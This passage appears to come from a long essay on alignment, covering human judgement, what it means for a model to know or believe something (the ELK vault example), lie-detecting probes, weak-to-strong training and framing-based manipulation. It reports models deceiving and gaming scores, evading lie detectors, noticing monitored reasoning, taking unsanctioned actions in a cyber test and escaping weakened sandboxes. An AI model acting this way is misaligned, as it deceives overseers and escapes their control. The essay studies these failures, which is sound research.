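She would have to repeat the measurements as AI systems improved, because judges' accuracy also depends on who is trying to convince them. Wen and colleagues' students became worse at judging programs when the model changed, although they were the same students. A test with last year's debaters may therefore be a poor guide to how the same judges will do against this year's. Irving and Askell reassured their readers that "The algorithms may change; humans will not," which is true in one sense. But they accept part of the point about debaters, since they want to test judges against the strongest ones available.

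Even a partial theory of human judgement could help a developer predict which judges will fail on questions that she can't check. For example, if people are swayed by the number of claims they read, whether or not the claims are true, she can expect their judgements to be less reliable wherever an AI system is free to argue at length, including on questions with no answer key.

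## What it means for an AI system to know or believe something

When people can't tell whether an AI system's answer is right, they can try to find out whether the system believes it. A developer might train the system to be honest, or build a lie detector that compares the system's statements with what happens inside it. A lie differs from a mistake because a liar believes that what he says is false. A defender of the priority claim can therefore argue that nobody can detect a machine's lies until someone has explained what it is for a machine to know or believe something.

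### Knowledge, belief and information

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge* starts from the traditional analysis, on which a person knows something if and only if it is true, she believes it, and her belief is justified. The justification condition excludes lucky guesses. If William believes for no reason that a coin will land tails, and it does, he did not know that it would.

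In 1963 the American philosopher Edmund Gettier published examples in which all three conditions hold and the person still doesn't seem to know. The Indian philosopher Dharmottara had described a similar case around the year 770. A thirsty traveller sees a mirage, believes there is water ahead, and walks to the spot, where he finds water under a rock. He had a good reason for his belief, but it was true only by luck. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gettier Problems*, almost all specialists agreed that Gettier had refuted the traditional analysis.

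Many philosophers tried to repair the definition of knowledge as justified true belief by adding a fourth condition, for instance that the person must not have inferred the belief from anything false. But a man might see a perfect robot dog in a field and believe, without inferring it from anything, that there is a dog in the field. If a real dog is lying out of sight a few feet away, his belief is true only by luck. Linda Zagzebski argued in 1994 that such repairs were bound to fail, because if a justified belief can meet the extra condition and still be false, anyone can build a new counterexample by adding a stroke of luck that makes it true. No analysis of knowledge has won wide acceptance.

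Teachers find out what their pupils know without a philosophical analysis of knowledge, and an AI developer often needs less than such an analysis would give her. If she is worried that a model could help someone make a poison, it matters whether the model has the right recipe, not whether it is justified in believing it. Some philosophers recognise a weak sense of "know" that requires only true belief, as when someone asks how many students know that Vienna is the capital of Austria. Luck matters more when the developer relies on the model's answers, because a model that was right by luck may be wrong next time.

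Belief is harder for a researcher to establish than justification. An atlas represents the position of Vienna without believing anything, and a historian of astrology can say what an astrologer would predict for next week without believing the prediction. Language models learn from the writings of both astronomers and astrologers, and to predict these texts well they have to represent what each group would write. So finding a claim represented inside a model does not by itself show that the model believes it.

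Even with people, it can be hard to say what someone believes. The philosopher Colin Radford imagined a man called Albert who thinks he doesn't know when Queen Elizabeth I died, guesses 1603, and gets that and most of the other quiz questions right. Radford held that Albert knows the date, since he evidently learned it once, but doesn't believe it. Others reply that he believes it without realising, or that he doesn't know it. The same question arises when a language model says it is unsure and then answers correctly.

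### The guarded diamond

In 2021 the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that Paul Christiano founded, described the problem of getting a model to report things it has worked out that its ordinary outputs don't reveal. It called this problem eliciting latent knowledge. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagine an AI system that operates a vault's machinery to protect a diamond. One part of the system, the predictor, takes a plan of action and predicts what the vault's camera will show. People watch the predicted video and approve plans that end with the diamond on its pedestal.

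The plans are too complicated for people to follow, so people might approve one in which a thief takes the diamond and tampers with the camera to keep it showing a diamond. But to predict the camera's image correctly, the predictor has to account for the tampering somewhere in its calculations. It seems to know about the tampering, in the ordinary sense of "know".

The developer therefore adds a second part, the reporter, which uses the predictor's calculations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" She trains it on simple scenes that people can judge with confidence, including some with obvious tampering. She hopes it will learn to translate what the predictor has computed into plain English. Christiano and colleagues call such a reporter a direct translator. But the reporter might instead learn to work out what a person would conclude from the video and the plan, which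 would make it a human simulator.

Both reporters answer every training question correctly, because people are right about all the training scenes. Training scores only the answers, so both get the same score. They differ only on thefts that would fool a person, and the developer has no reliable labels for those. If people mislabelled 50 of 10,000 training scenes, the human simulator, which copies their mistakes, would match all 10,000 labels, while the direct translator would match 9,950. Training would then favour the wrong reporter, much as an agent can learn to hide its errors when its judge has false beliefs.

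Christiano and colleagues say it isn't obvious whether training a reporter would produce a human simulator. They want a method that works even in the worst case, so they reject any method for which someone can describe a plausible failure. They favour extra cameras but don't want to depend on them, because a system that searches for plans with good-looking results may find one that fools every camera.

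The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes one proposed remedy, which uses two situations that look identical on camera, one with the diamond safe and one with it stolen. The human simulator must give the same answer in both, but the direct translator won't, so the developer could reward reporters whose answers depend on what is really happening. However, a reporter could also earn this reward by changing its answer in response to some other hidden difference, such as which door the thief used.

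Christiano and colleagues use "know" in its everyday sense and think that facts such as whether somebody tampered with a camera are not "philosophically fraught". A developer who asks an AI system about the camera understands the question but lacks a way to reward the right answer, so a definition of knowledge would not help her much.

She may also need a way to translate between the predictor's description of the world and her own. A person thinks of the diamond as being in the vault, in the robber's bag or abroad. The predictor might instead record what is at each point in space, in which case a program could search the points for the diamond and report where it is. If the predictor described the world in a way that had no such simple relation to ours, nobody would know how to write the program, or how to recognise a reporter that had learned to translate. Christiano and colleagues regard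 this as the hardest part of the problem. Analyses of knowledge don't cover it, because they assume that the person who knows and the person who asks are talking about the same things.

The vault example can also produce a Gettier case. Suppose a thief makes the camera show an old recording of the diamond and then fails to open the case. A reporter that relies on the camera will output that the diamond is safe. This is true, and the camera has been reliable until now. The developer needs to find out that the answer came from an old recording, whether or not it counts as knowledge.

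### Trying to define knowledge in physical terms

Alex Flint, another alignment researcher, wanted to find out what a system knows without asking it. In *Problems facing a correspondence theory of knowledge* (2021), he gives the example of a robot vacuum cleaner that has learned a lot about the psychology of the people it lives with. If it could deceive them, they couldn't rely on its answers. A commenter suggested looking at which bets it would accept, but Flint replied that it might lose money on purpose to seem less intelligent than it was. He therefore looked for a physical definition of knowledge, asking what it would mean for knowledge to be accumulating in one corner of a sealed shipping container with animals, plants and computers inside.

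His first attempt at a definition was that a region accumulates knowledge if it looks more and more like its surroundings, as a paper map does when someone adds the towns. But a computer can store the same map as a string of ones and zeros that looks nothing like the landscape.

He then tried mutual information, which measures how much you can learn about one thing by examining another. Suppose an object is equally likely to be in any of eight places. You need three yes-or-no questions to find it, since each answer halves the possibilities. If a computer has recorded the object's position, examining the computer saves you all three questions, so the two share three bits of information, whatever code the computer uses. However, light bounces off the object onto everything else in the container and alters each surface very slightly. In principle, the computer's metal case therefore contains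 the three bits as well, and by this definition a rock orbiting the Earth would be constantly learning about human affairs. The definition also misses some real learning. A computer that maps its own circuits with a microscope is gaining knowledge, but everything already has as much mutual information with itself as possible, so the measure doesn't rise as the computer learns.

One reader was willing to say that the rock has knowledge. TAG asked how knowledge could then ever be absent. The reader answered that a thing can still lack knowledge of a particular fact. That is true, but it would not help the owner of the vacuum cleaner work out whether it understands her or has only been in the same room.

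Flint's third definition counts information as knowledge only if it is stored digitally, as in a computer's ones and zeros, and someone can predict how it will change without tracking individual atoms. This excludes the rock and the metal case. But under this definition, a computer that stores everything its camera records accumulates more knowledge than a woman who forgets most of the details but understands what happened.

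The fourth definition ties knowledge to action. In *Knowledge is not just precipitation of action*, Flint (2021) compares three go-karts on a track. The first uses a camera to work out the shape of the next bend and plans its turn. If we froze the world as it entered a right-hand bend and replaced the bend with a left-hand one, it would drive worse than if it had approached a left-hand bend from the start, because it had already planned to turn right. The second kart drives straight until it hits a wall and then corrects its course. The third drives the same way but records everything on a hard drive. The swap affects neither of them. Flint proposes that a system has accumulated knowledge of its surroundings to the extent that swaps like these make it perform worse. This definition correctly implies that the first kart has accumulated knowledge and the third has not.

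The fourth definition fails for a ship whose crew draw an accurate map of a coastline and then drown in a storm before anyone uses it. Nobody's actions ever depended on the map, so under this definition no knowledge accumulated on board, but anyone who had visited the ship would have seen it accumulating. The example matters for safety because the owner of the vacuum cleaner would like to find out what the machine has learned before it acts on that knowledge.

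Another commenter, Charlie Steiner, suggested that we count the map as knowledge because we expect somebody could read it. If so, whether a thing contains knowledge depends partly on who might use it, and we can't tell by inspecting the thing alone. Flint came to think that knowledge has a lot to do with usefulness for a goal, so he would also have to define goals.

Four failures don't prove that there is no physical definition, and Flint made the task very hard by refusing to assume even that the container held any agents or computers. Someone studying a neural network can assume much more, because she knows which numbers it computes and in what order. She can also run it a million times with one thing changed, so the swapped bend is a practical experiment for her, even though it doesn't define knowledge.

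### Looking for beliefs inside language models

Several teams have searched for beliefs in the numbers that a language model computes as it processes a sentence. In 2023, Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell used thousands of statements labeled true or false to train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict from these numbers whether a statement was true. It was right 71% to 83% of the time, depending on the model. But because such a probe learns from the researchers' labels, it may detect some feature other than truth that the statements with the same label share.

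Collin Burns and colleagues had already devised a method that needs no labels. They paired each statement with its negation and looked for a pattern that gave the pair probabilities adding up to 1, but not one half each. If "Paris is in France" gets 0.95, for instance, "Paris is not in France" should get 0.05. They reasoned that few patterns other than truth would behave like this.

Later in 2023, the philosophers Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann tested both methods in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*. When they applied probes trained on ordinary statements to statements containing the word "not", accuracy fell to roughly chance. A probe that had found the model's beliefs should have worked on those statements too. With the second method, they found patterns that met its conditions well but were poor at separating true statements from false ones.

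They also objected that other properties besides truth behave this way under negation. If most people would agree that Paris is in France, most would deny that it isn't, so "what most people would say" satisfies the conditions just as well. The two differ only on common misconceptions, just as the direct translator and the human simulator differ only on thefts that fool people.

Levinstein and Herrmann left open whether language models have beliefs. Some critics argue that a system trained only to predict the next word cannot have any. Levinstein and Herrmann answered that natural selection rewarded our ancestors only for surviving and reproducing, yet they developed beliefs because keeping track of the truth helped them do so. It might also help a model predict words, but experiments are needed to find out whether it does.

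In 2024 Lennart Bürger and two colleagues found a technical solution to part of the problem with negation. They identified one pattern that tracks truth in sentences with and without "not", and another that reverses when a sentence contains "not". Probes trained only on sentences without "not" had picked up a mixture of the two. By separating them, the researchers could tell simple true statements from false ones with 94% accuracy. Philosophers had given them more reason to look for these patterns by insisting that belief in something goes with disbelief in its negation.

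Herrmann and Levinstein then proposed four conditions for treating a pattern inside a model as a representation of belief.

| Condition | What it requires | A pattern that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | On subjects the model should know well, the pattern mostly marks true statements as true | One that marks any sentence about Europe as true |
| Coherence | The values for related statements fit together | One that gives 0.8 to both "it is raining" and "it is not raining" |
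| Uniformity | The same pattern works across subjects | One that works for cities but not for chemistry |
| Use | The model relies on the pattern when it produces its output | A trace of a fact that no later step of the calculation draws on |

A model, like a person, can meet each condition to varying degrees. The use condition separates a belief from the marks that light leaves on a computer's case, which the computer doesn't use. Researchers can test for use by altering the pattern and checking whether the output changes. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark did this in 2023, when they shifted a model's internal numbers along a "truth" direction and it began to treat false statements as true.

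"What most people would say" might still meet all four conditions if the model relied on it when answering questions. To distinguish it from belief, a researcher would need tasks in which popular errors lead to failure, such as writing a program that works only if a widely believed claim about the computer is false. Herrmann and Levinstein's list shows why researchers need such tasks but doesn't supply them.

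### Telling a person's belief from a fact

An honest assistant must distinguish the facts from what its user believes. The human simulator fails at this by giving a person's belief when asked for the fact. Language models have often made the opposite mistake of correcting a belief when asked to report it. In Stanford's *Why AI still struggles to tell fact from belief* (2025), James Zou imagines telling ChatGPT that he believes people use only 10% of their brains, then asking what fraction he believes they use. The model explains that this is a myth instead of answering "10%".

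Suzgun, Zou and colleagues tested 24 models on 13,000 questions about facts, knowledge and belief. Some of the questions took the form "I believe that X. Do I believe that X?", to which the answer is always yes. Dolan (2025), in *Scientists just uncovered a major limitation in how AI models understand truth and belief*, reports that GPT-4o answered correctly 98.2% of the time when X was true but 64.4% when it was false. DeepSeek R1's accuracy fell from over 90% to 14.4%. According to Nature Asia's *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025), models released from May 2024 onwards were on average 34.3% less likely to acknowledge a user's false belief than a true one, hardly better than the 38.6% for older models. When the false belief was Mary's rather than the user's, accuracy fell by only 1.6% for newer models and 15.5% for older ones.

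Models that can handle Mary's false beliefs presumably have some grasp of false belief. Nguyen and Salim (2026), in *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It*, identified what goes wrong when the false belief is the user's. They gave ten models the same statements with 18 different expressions in place of "I believe". On average, accuracy was 28 percentage points lower for false claims than for true ones with "I believe" and 50 points lower with "I vaguely remember", but 14 points higher with "I seriously doubt". When a model tried to check the claim in its written reasoning, it answered correctly about a false belief only 25.1% of the time, compared with 75.8% when it reasoned in some other way.

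The models had been judging whether a claim was true, although the question didn't ask that. When Nguyen and Salim told them not to check facts, accuracy on false claims rose from 48.3% to 80.7% for "believe" and three similar expressions. When they told the models to check, it fell to 37.2%. Most of the original failures on these expressions were therefore not due to an inability to represent a false belief.

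Nguyen and Salim tested only models with downloadable weights and at most 70 billion parameters. Stronger models have done better on related tests. In one experiment in *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind* (2026), a person doesn't know that an object has moved from a blue container to a red one. People's guesses about where she will look can shift towards red because they know the object is there. GPT-5 gave blue a probability of about 100% in every condition, while GPT-4o gave it 43% in one condition and about 77% in others. *Frontier models still lag behind humans at robust belief* describes a stricter test that gives credit only if a model gets every version of a question right. GPT-4 scored 12.3 on it in 2023 and GPT-5.5 scored 67.4 in 2026, compared with 87.5 for people. Newer models have since replaced GPT-5.5.

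This progress is only partly reassuring. A system that can distinguish what a person believes from what is true can correct her tactfully, but it can also work out which lies she would accept.

### Honesty without an analysis of knowledge

Researchers who measure honesty have mostly worked around the question of what it means for a model to believe something by choosing a definition they can apply. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) counts a reply as a lie if someone has instructed the model to deceive and it gives a wrong answer about a statement it otherwise gets right. In a 2025 test called MASK, researchers similarly ask a model neutral questions and treat its consistent answers as its beliefs. They then give it a reason to say something else, such as a role doing public relations for a company with something to hide. This method let them measure honesty separately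 from accuracy, and they found that larger models were more accurate but no more honest.

Honesty training has also made progress. In December 2025 OpenAI described a version of GPT-5 that it had trained to follow each answer with a confession, a separate report on whether the model had done what it was told. The trainers rewarded the confession only for being honest, and admitting a fault never lowered the score for the answer. On tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke the rules without confessing 4.4% of the time on average. OpenAI attributed most of these cases to confusion rather than deceit. To make that distinction, it had to judge what the model had understood, which again raises the question of what it means for a model to know something.

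Lie detectors for AI models have done very well on lies that researchers arranged. In 2025 a team at Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, built probes that caught 95% to 99% of a model's deceptive responses while wrongly flagging 1% of ordinary ones. It was unclear whether such probes would also work on a model that had its own reasons to hide something.

In *Did you lie?*, Cooney (2026) tested four lie detectors, including on 13 models trained to hold hidden beliefs and say the opposite. To confirm that a model held the belief, he checked that it appeared in the model's written reasoning and affected how the model handled new tasks. Across 31 models prompted to lie, all four detectors worked better on more capable models. On the 13 trained models, the three detectors that used internal numbers or word probabilities did much worse. Only an AI judge that read the written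 reasoning still did well, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82, where guessing would score 0.5. Even that score overstates the judge's accuracy, because Cooney had chosen models whose beliefs showed up in their reasoning. He concludes that current detectors can't support confident claims about what a model believes.

A score of 0.82 is also less useful when lies are rare. Suppose the judge catches 82% of lies and wrongly flags 18% of honest answers, and 100 of 10,000 answers are lies. It would flag 82 lies and 1,782 honest answers, so fewer than one in twenty flagged answers would be a lie.

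A model can also learn to evade methods for detecting what it knows. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) presents a method for reading out knowledge that a model won't reveal, along with a model trained to evade that method. The paper recommends using the method as one of several signals in an audit.

These results partly support the reply that work on honesty can go ahead without an analysis of knowledge. Cooney found the detectors' weakness by experiment without needing an agreed definition, but he did need some account of belief to build the experiment. He treated a belief as something that appears in a model's reasoning and carries over to new tasks, which is close to what Herrmann and Levinstein mean by use. If he had instead counted whatever a model said under neutral questioning as its belief, as MASK does, he would have missed a model that told the same lie every time.

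Someone could write the modest account of machine belief needed here without knowing how people form their beliefs or how well they know their own minds, although the writer would probably borrow the idea of belief from the human case.

### Cases that ordinary usage leaves open

Everyday words such as "believe" and "lie" are good enough when the signs of belief agree. If a model writes in its private reasoning that a test failed, works around the failure in its code, and then tells the user that every test passed, it lied about the test. People can judge this without a theory of belief, just as they can judge that an atlas believes nothing, or that a model isn't lying when it plays a villain in a story the user asked for.

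The ordinary use of "believe" gives less guidance when the evidence about a model's beliefs conflicts. A model might say that the diamond is safe and reason in writing as if it were, while a probe that has worked well elsewhere indicates that the diamond is gone. The model may be concealing what it knows, or the probe may have detected a trace that the model never uses. The developer can alter the internal pattern that the probe detects and see whether the model's plans change. If they change only a little, and only in some situations, the ordinary meaning of "believe" doesn't settle whether that is enough to count as belief.

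It is also unclear whether a system knows what it could work out. Most people don't know what 384,384 × 20,201 is until they use a calculator. A model may be able to produce 7,764,941,184 in a few lines of working. Suppose a developer asks it to list the security holes in a program, and it leaves out one that it would have found with another minute's reasoning. She could say that it hid a hole it knew about or that it didn't look hard enough, and the two call for different remedies. She can find out how much reasoning the model needed to find the hole, and whether it stops short more often when finding a hole would leave it worse off. If it does, she has a reason to retrain it, whether or not it knew about this hole.

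## Safety methods that do without a theory of human reasoning

Opponents of the priority claim think that most alignment work can proceed by correcting faults, without first settling questions about human reasoning and self-knowledge. They have several independent reasons, so the others can still hold if one fails.

### Learning judgement from examples

Children and computers both learn to recognise cats without a definition. For decades programmers tried to write rules about ears and whiskers, but their programs failed on a cat curled up behind a cushion. Programs that learned from labelled photographs did far better, although the people who wrote the labels could not have explained how they recognised a cat. An opponent of the priority claim expects good judgement to work in the same way. If people can tell a helpful answer from a harmful one, developers can train a model on their verdicts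 without knowing how people reach them. As premise 2 requires, the labels are still evidence only in light of some account of the people who wrote them, but for cats that account need only say that people are nearly always right.

Examples are less useful in cases unlike any of them. Stuart Armstrong, who proved with Mindermann that behaviour does not determine what a person wants, discusses this problem in the podcast interview *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (AXRP, 2022). He uses the term "model splintering" for the breakdown of the concepts on which a goal was built. Physicists, for example, once explained light as waves in a substance called the ether. When they gave up the ether, their older results did not all become false, but they had to fit them into a new theory.

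A learned concept of consent could fail in a new case. Suppose a system has learned about consent from examples of people who signed contracts and people who refused. It now has to judge whether a woman consented to a contract that her AI assistant signed while she slept. The definitions "the person agreed" and "the person or someone acting for them agreed" fit all the examples equally well but give opposite answers here.

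In 2018 Paul Christiano proposed calling an AI system aligned with a person if it is trying to do what she wants, whether or not it succeeds. A system that buys her apples because it thinks she likes them, when she prefers oranges, is aligned but mistaken. It would also decide whether to ask her first. If the wrong fruit would bother her four times as much as being asked, it should ask whenever it thinks the chance of a mistake is above one in four. Such a system doesn't have to know what is good or how people reason.

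But developers can't directly reward a system for trying to do what people want. They can only reward its behaviour, and a system that aimed only at a high rating would behave the same way. Christiano, who helped to invent RLHF, now thinks that something like this has happened. *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026) describes models that pursue high scores and increasingly cheat, lie and manipulate people to get them. When developers penalise the cheating, the models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly. If this is right, the problem is what the models are trying to do, and a better account of what people want would not fix it.

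Researchers have tested whether a model can learn good judgement from worse judges. In December 2023 Collin Burns and colleagues, then at OpenAI, let a small model play the part of the human supervisor. It labelled a set of questions, with many mistakes, and they trained a much larger model on those labels. They measured success by the share of the gap between the two models that this training recovered:

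(large model trained on the small model's labels − small model) / (large model trained on correct labels − small model).

If the small model is right 60% of the time, and the large one is right 75% of the time when trained on the faulty labels and 90% when trained on correct ones, then training on the faulty labels has recovered 15 of the 30 points between 60% and 90%, or half the gap. On language tasks, the best method recovered nearly 80% of the gap between a model of GPT-2's size and GPT-4. The large model had evidently learned something about the tasks already, so it could learn the general pattern in the labels without copying many of the mistakes. But on predicting which chatbot answers people prefer, the task most like RLHF, simple training on the faulty labels recovered only about 10%.

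In 2024, Peter Hase and colleagues trained models on easy questions with correct answers and tested them on hard ones. The models usually improved 70% to 100% as much as they would have if trained on hard questions. Opponents of the priority claim need results like this one, which suggests that what models learn from questions people can judge may carry over to questions they can't.

By 2026 AI systems were doing this research. Anthropic reported in April that two of its researchers had spent a week on one such problem and recovered 23% of the gap, and that a team of AI agents then recovered 97% within days. The agents' method brought no clear gain when Anthropic tried it on one of its commercial models.

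All these percentages come from questions with an answer key, which is needed to compute the gap. The experimenters also used the key to choose the best method. Burns and colleagues pointed out that a large model may have no easy way to imitate a small model's peculiar mistakes, but could imitate human mistakes very well because it has read an enormous amount of human writing. It would then behave like the human simulator in the vault.

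### Keeping models of people out of the machine

Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant argued in 2019 that researchers should look for ways to build powerful AI without giving it a model of human beings. They imagine an AI system that designs a transport network for a new city. Engineers test it on invented cities, and its plans look sensible and come with good arguments. Kumar and Garrabrant would trust these plans more if the system had no model of people. If it can predict what engineers will approve, it may have designed a network that wins their approval without being good, and the engineers can't rule this out just because they approve of the plan.

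Suppose that one plan in five has a serious flaw and that the engineers miss one flaw in ten. If the system ignored their opinions when it made its plans, out of 1,000 plans they would pass the 800 good ones and 20 of the 200 flawed ones, so about 2% of the plans they passed would be flawed. If the system instead chose only plans it predicted the engineers would pass, and predicted accurately, they would pass all 1,000, and 20% of those would be flawed. The engineers are equally careful in both cases, but in the second their inspection doesn't filter out any flawed plans.

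Kumar and Garrabrant had other worries, including that a sufficiently detailed model of a person might itself be able to suffer. Their point about inspection matters most here because it treats an AI system's understanding of people as a hazard. A defender of the priority claim can accept this despite the apparent conflict, because she wants researchers to understand human reasoning and need not want machines to. An engineer can study her own blind spots and keep the results to herself, but scientists normally publish, and developers train models on what scientists publish. A model trained on a careful paper about the flaws that inspectors miss could learn how to get past inspectors.

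Kumar and Garrabrant saw that their proposal might leave AI systems with little to do. To design a transport network, for example, a system needs information about passengers, such as that they dislike waiting and can't walk ten kilometres to a station. Even the height of a train door carries information about human bodies. Developers have since done the opposite and built their most capable systems from human writing. Those systems can now out-argue champion debaters, and one of them, Google's Gemini 4 Argon, noted during a test that evaluators were reading its reasoning, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026).

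It is too late, then, to keep models of people out of the leading systems, but developers can still look for checks that don't depend on anyone's approval. For example, the city could simulate a day's traffic on each proposed network and count how long passengers wait. Even knowing everything about the engineers would not help a system in that test, though knowing how the simulation works might.

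### How much philosophy safety needs

In *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes here for himself, agrees with Armstrong that AI systems will have to extend human concepts to unfamiliar cases. He considers this a philosophical task, like asking whether our moral views allow medical experiments on pigs. There may be no objectively correct way to do it, but people may still care a great deal that AI systems do it in a way they would endorse. But he thinks others have exaggerated how much philosophy is needed for safety.

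He begins with the worst things an AI system could do, such as killing everybody, copying itself out of its developer's control or lying about its motives. Nobody needs sophisticated philosophy to see that these are bad. So far, real incidents support his view. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), UK AISI asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. In nine of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations. Once investigators had the records, they didn't need a theory of permission to call these actions unsanctioned.

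Carlsmith's point removes the need to define bad behaviour, but we still have to find it, which is harder than recognising it. Everyone agrees that a model shouldn't lie about its motives, for example, but current lie detectors do poorly on models with hidden beliefs.

Carlsmith also argues that a concept need not be perfect before anyone gives it to an AI system. It has to withstand only the optimisation that the system will actually apply to it. Carlsmith is replying to Yudkowsky, who has argued that people could not even build a machine to make as many paperclips as possible, because it would drift towards odd objects that it counted as paperclips and we didn't. If a machine's concept of a paperclip is wrong about one design in a million, an office assistant that picks from a catalogue of 500 products will probably never encounter an error, but a machine that searches a trillion designs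 for the cheapest will have about a million errors to choose from. Using the concept as a limit instead of a target also helps. A system that must answer questions honestly applies less optimisation to its concept of honesty than one that must be as honest as possible.

Carlsmith grants that limits also have a weakness, because a system forbidden to do one thing can look for the closest thing it is still allowed to do. A developer seldom knows in advance how hard a system will search. The figure that reassured her about the office assistant is not evidence about its successor, so she has to check again with each new model.

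Finally, Carlsmith thinks that many deep questions can wait. A good future may depend on learning which beings are conscious or what makes an action right, but developers don't need to answer these questions, or even know how people eventually will, before building a safe assistant. People often get philosophical questions wrong without disaster. Where a concept becomes unclear, less may also be at stake. For example, someone who values life may wonder whether a self-copying pattern in a computer program is alive, but the features that make her unsure also make the pattern matter less to her.

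This holds only while mistakes can be undone. Carlsmith says that early decisions about settling space and governing the world might be hard to undo. Deciding which mistakes people can undo also takes judgement, but it is a much smaller task than settling the questions themselves. A hospital can write rules about which treatments to try first without a complete theory of health.

### The exception for manipulation

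Carlsmith thinks the problem of manipulation cannot be postponed, because he would count systematic manipulation of people by AI systems as an existential catastrophe. Yet apart from obvious cases such as brainwashing, people have no good account of what counts as manipulation. It is unclear, for example, whether an emotional appeal does. Very capable systems will predict how people respond far better than an advertiser can, so they will face choices that no human has had to make.

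AI systems often won't be able to ask a person. The situation may be too complicated to explain, or there may be no time. The system may also foresee that the person's answer will depend on how it words the question, in which case it would be choosing the answer by choosing the wording.

A medical choice shows how this could happen. A man with lung cancer asks an AI system whether to have surgery or radiation. Of 100 patients who have surgery, 10 die during or soon after the operation and 34 are alive five years later. Nobody dies during radiation treatment, but only 22 in 100 are alive five years later. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described an experiment with such figures in 1986. 18% of people chose radiation when they read how many patients lived, but 44% chose it when they read the same facts as numbers of deaths.

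If the system invents a figure or leaves out the deaths in surgery, it has clearly done wrong, as Carlsmith's general view predicts. But suppose it can tell that this man will choose surgery if it talks about survivors, and radiation if it talks about deaths. Then it foresees how any true answer it gives will affect his choice. It could give him both versions, but he may go by whichever comes last. It could ask which he prefers, but he might reasonably want to know what difference it makes.

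One partial solution is a rule that the system must not choose its words based on which treatment they will lead patients to choose. A developer can test whether the system follows it without a theory of persuasion. She tells the system in some runs that the hospital earns more from surgery and in others that it earns more from radiation, then compares how often simulated patients choose each treatment in the two sets of runs. She doesn't have to understand the conversations, so the test might work even on exchanges too complicated for anyone to follow.

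Here too, much depends on how hard the system searches. If its developers also reward it when patients say afterwards that they felt sure of their decision, training will favour any wording that makes people feel sure. The system could pass the test about money and still push patients towards whichever treatment is easier to feel sure about.

The system could also follow the rule and still serve the man badly, for example by tossing a coin to choose between the two wordings. Few people would call that manipulation, but if he is like the people in the experiment, there is about a one-in-four chance that the coin toss determines his treatment. To do better, the system needs some idea of which choice is more truly his, and he may have no settled preference, like Joe with the cake and the fruit. A doctor faces the same difficulty, but she sees a few hundred patients a year. A system that advised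 a million patients and always talked about deaths would lead about 260,000 more of them to choose radiation than if it always talked about survivors.

The exception is real, but a rule and an experiment can deal with part of it. The rest is a normative assumption about which influences on a choice people should accept. Research on how wording affects choices would inform that assumption, and this is probably the best example of alignment requiring some knowledge of human reasoning. That knowledge is also needed soon. In *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, Carlsmith suggests that people could first build AI systems that don't go rogue and later use them to work on the more delicate questions, but the systems people consult in the meantime will already be able to manipulate them. A researcher who asks such a system whether it is safe to continue is in much the same position as the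 man with cancer.

### Safety as an empirical matter

Many people in AI companies would rather run experiments than argue about concepts such as autonomy. Anthropic took this view in a 2023 statement on safety, writing that the range of possible AI systems, failures and remedies is "difficult to traverse from the armchair alone". It did not know whether alignment would be easy, hard or nearly impossible, so it planned work for each case and expected to learn from experiments which was true.

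Defenders of this approach sometimes appeal to David Hume, who argued in the eighteenth century that people learn what causes what only from experience. He wrote that Adam could not have worked out from the look of water that it would drown him. Defenders argue that, similarly, nobody can deduce what a superintelligent machine would do just from the idea of one. They think people should watch how real systems behave and distrust long chains of reasoning, because any step may be wrong.

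If Hume is right, his argument counts against optimistic forecasts as much as pessimistic ones. Someone who says that the future of AI can't be predicted can't consistently put the danger below one in two hundred. His argument also implies that people might have to build very powerful systems to find out whether it was safe to build them.

Hume also posed a problem for empiricists by arguing that experience cannot prove that the future will resemble the past. Bertrand Russell's example was a chicken whose farmer feeds it every morning until the day he wrings its neck. Unlike Fermi's team, which knew how to extrapolate from a small pile of uranium to a larger one, the chicken had only its past feedings to go on. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* cites a formal version of this argument, which shows that no finite number of observations can in general establish how a system will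 behave over an unlimited range of inputs.

An empiricist can accept this and aim for something less than a certificate. *Why "Solving Alignment" Is Likely a Category Mistake*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, compares alignment to bringing up children, which parents never finish but can do well by noticing problems and responding. The essay also mentions that a well-behaved twelve-year-old may be deleting his browsing history. This is a difficulty for the approach, because people can correct only the faults they notice.

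### What the tests of Mythos 5.2 found

Anthropic's recent tests are among the best evidence for empiricism. AI agents often work inside a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits which files and networks they can reach. To test its Claude models, Anthropic weakened some sandboxes and gave the models tasks inside them, most of which they could complete only by getting out. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of more than 1,800 scenarios, and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%.

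*Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) describes a similar test that separates looking outside the sandbox from doing something wrong there. Recent Claude models still reached outside in a fifth to a third of cases. Clubic's *Anthropic a tendu 1 700 pièges à Claude pour voir s'il s'échappe* reports how often they used what they found in a way that no reasonable reading of the task allowed.

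| Model | Used outside credentials or files (over 1,800 scenarios) | Misused what it found (Siren) | Raised the possibility of a test in its reasoning (Siren) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 39% | 25.8% | 29% to 36% for the two older models |
| Mythos 5.1 | 21% | 12.7% | as above |
| Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% | 0.6% to 1.6% for the four recent models | 43% to 67% for the four recent models |

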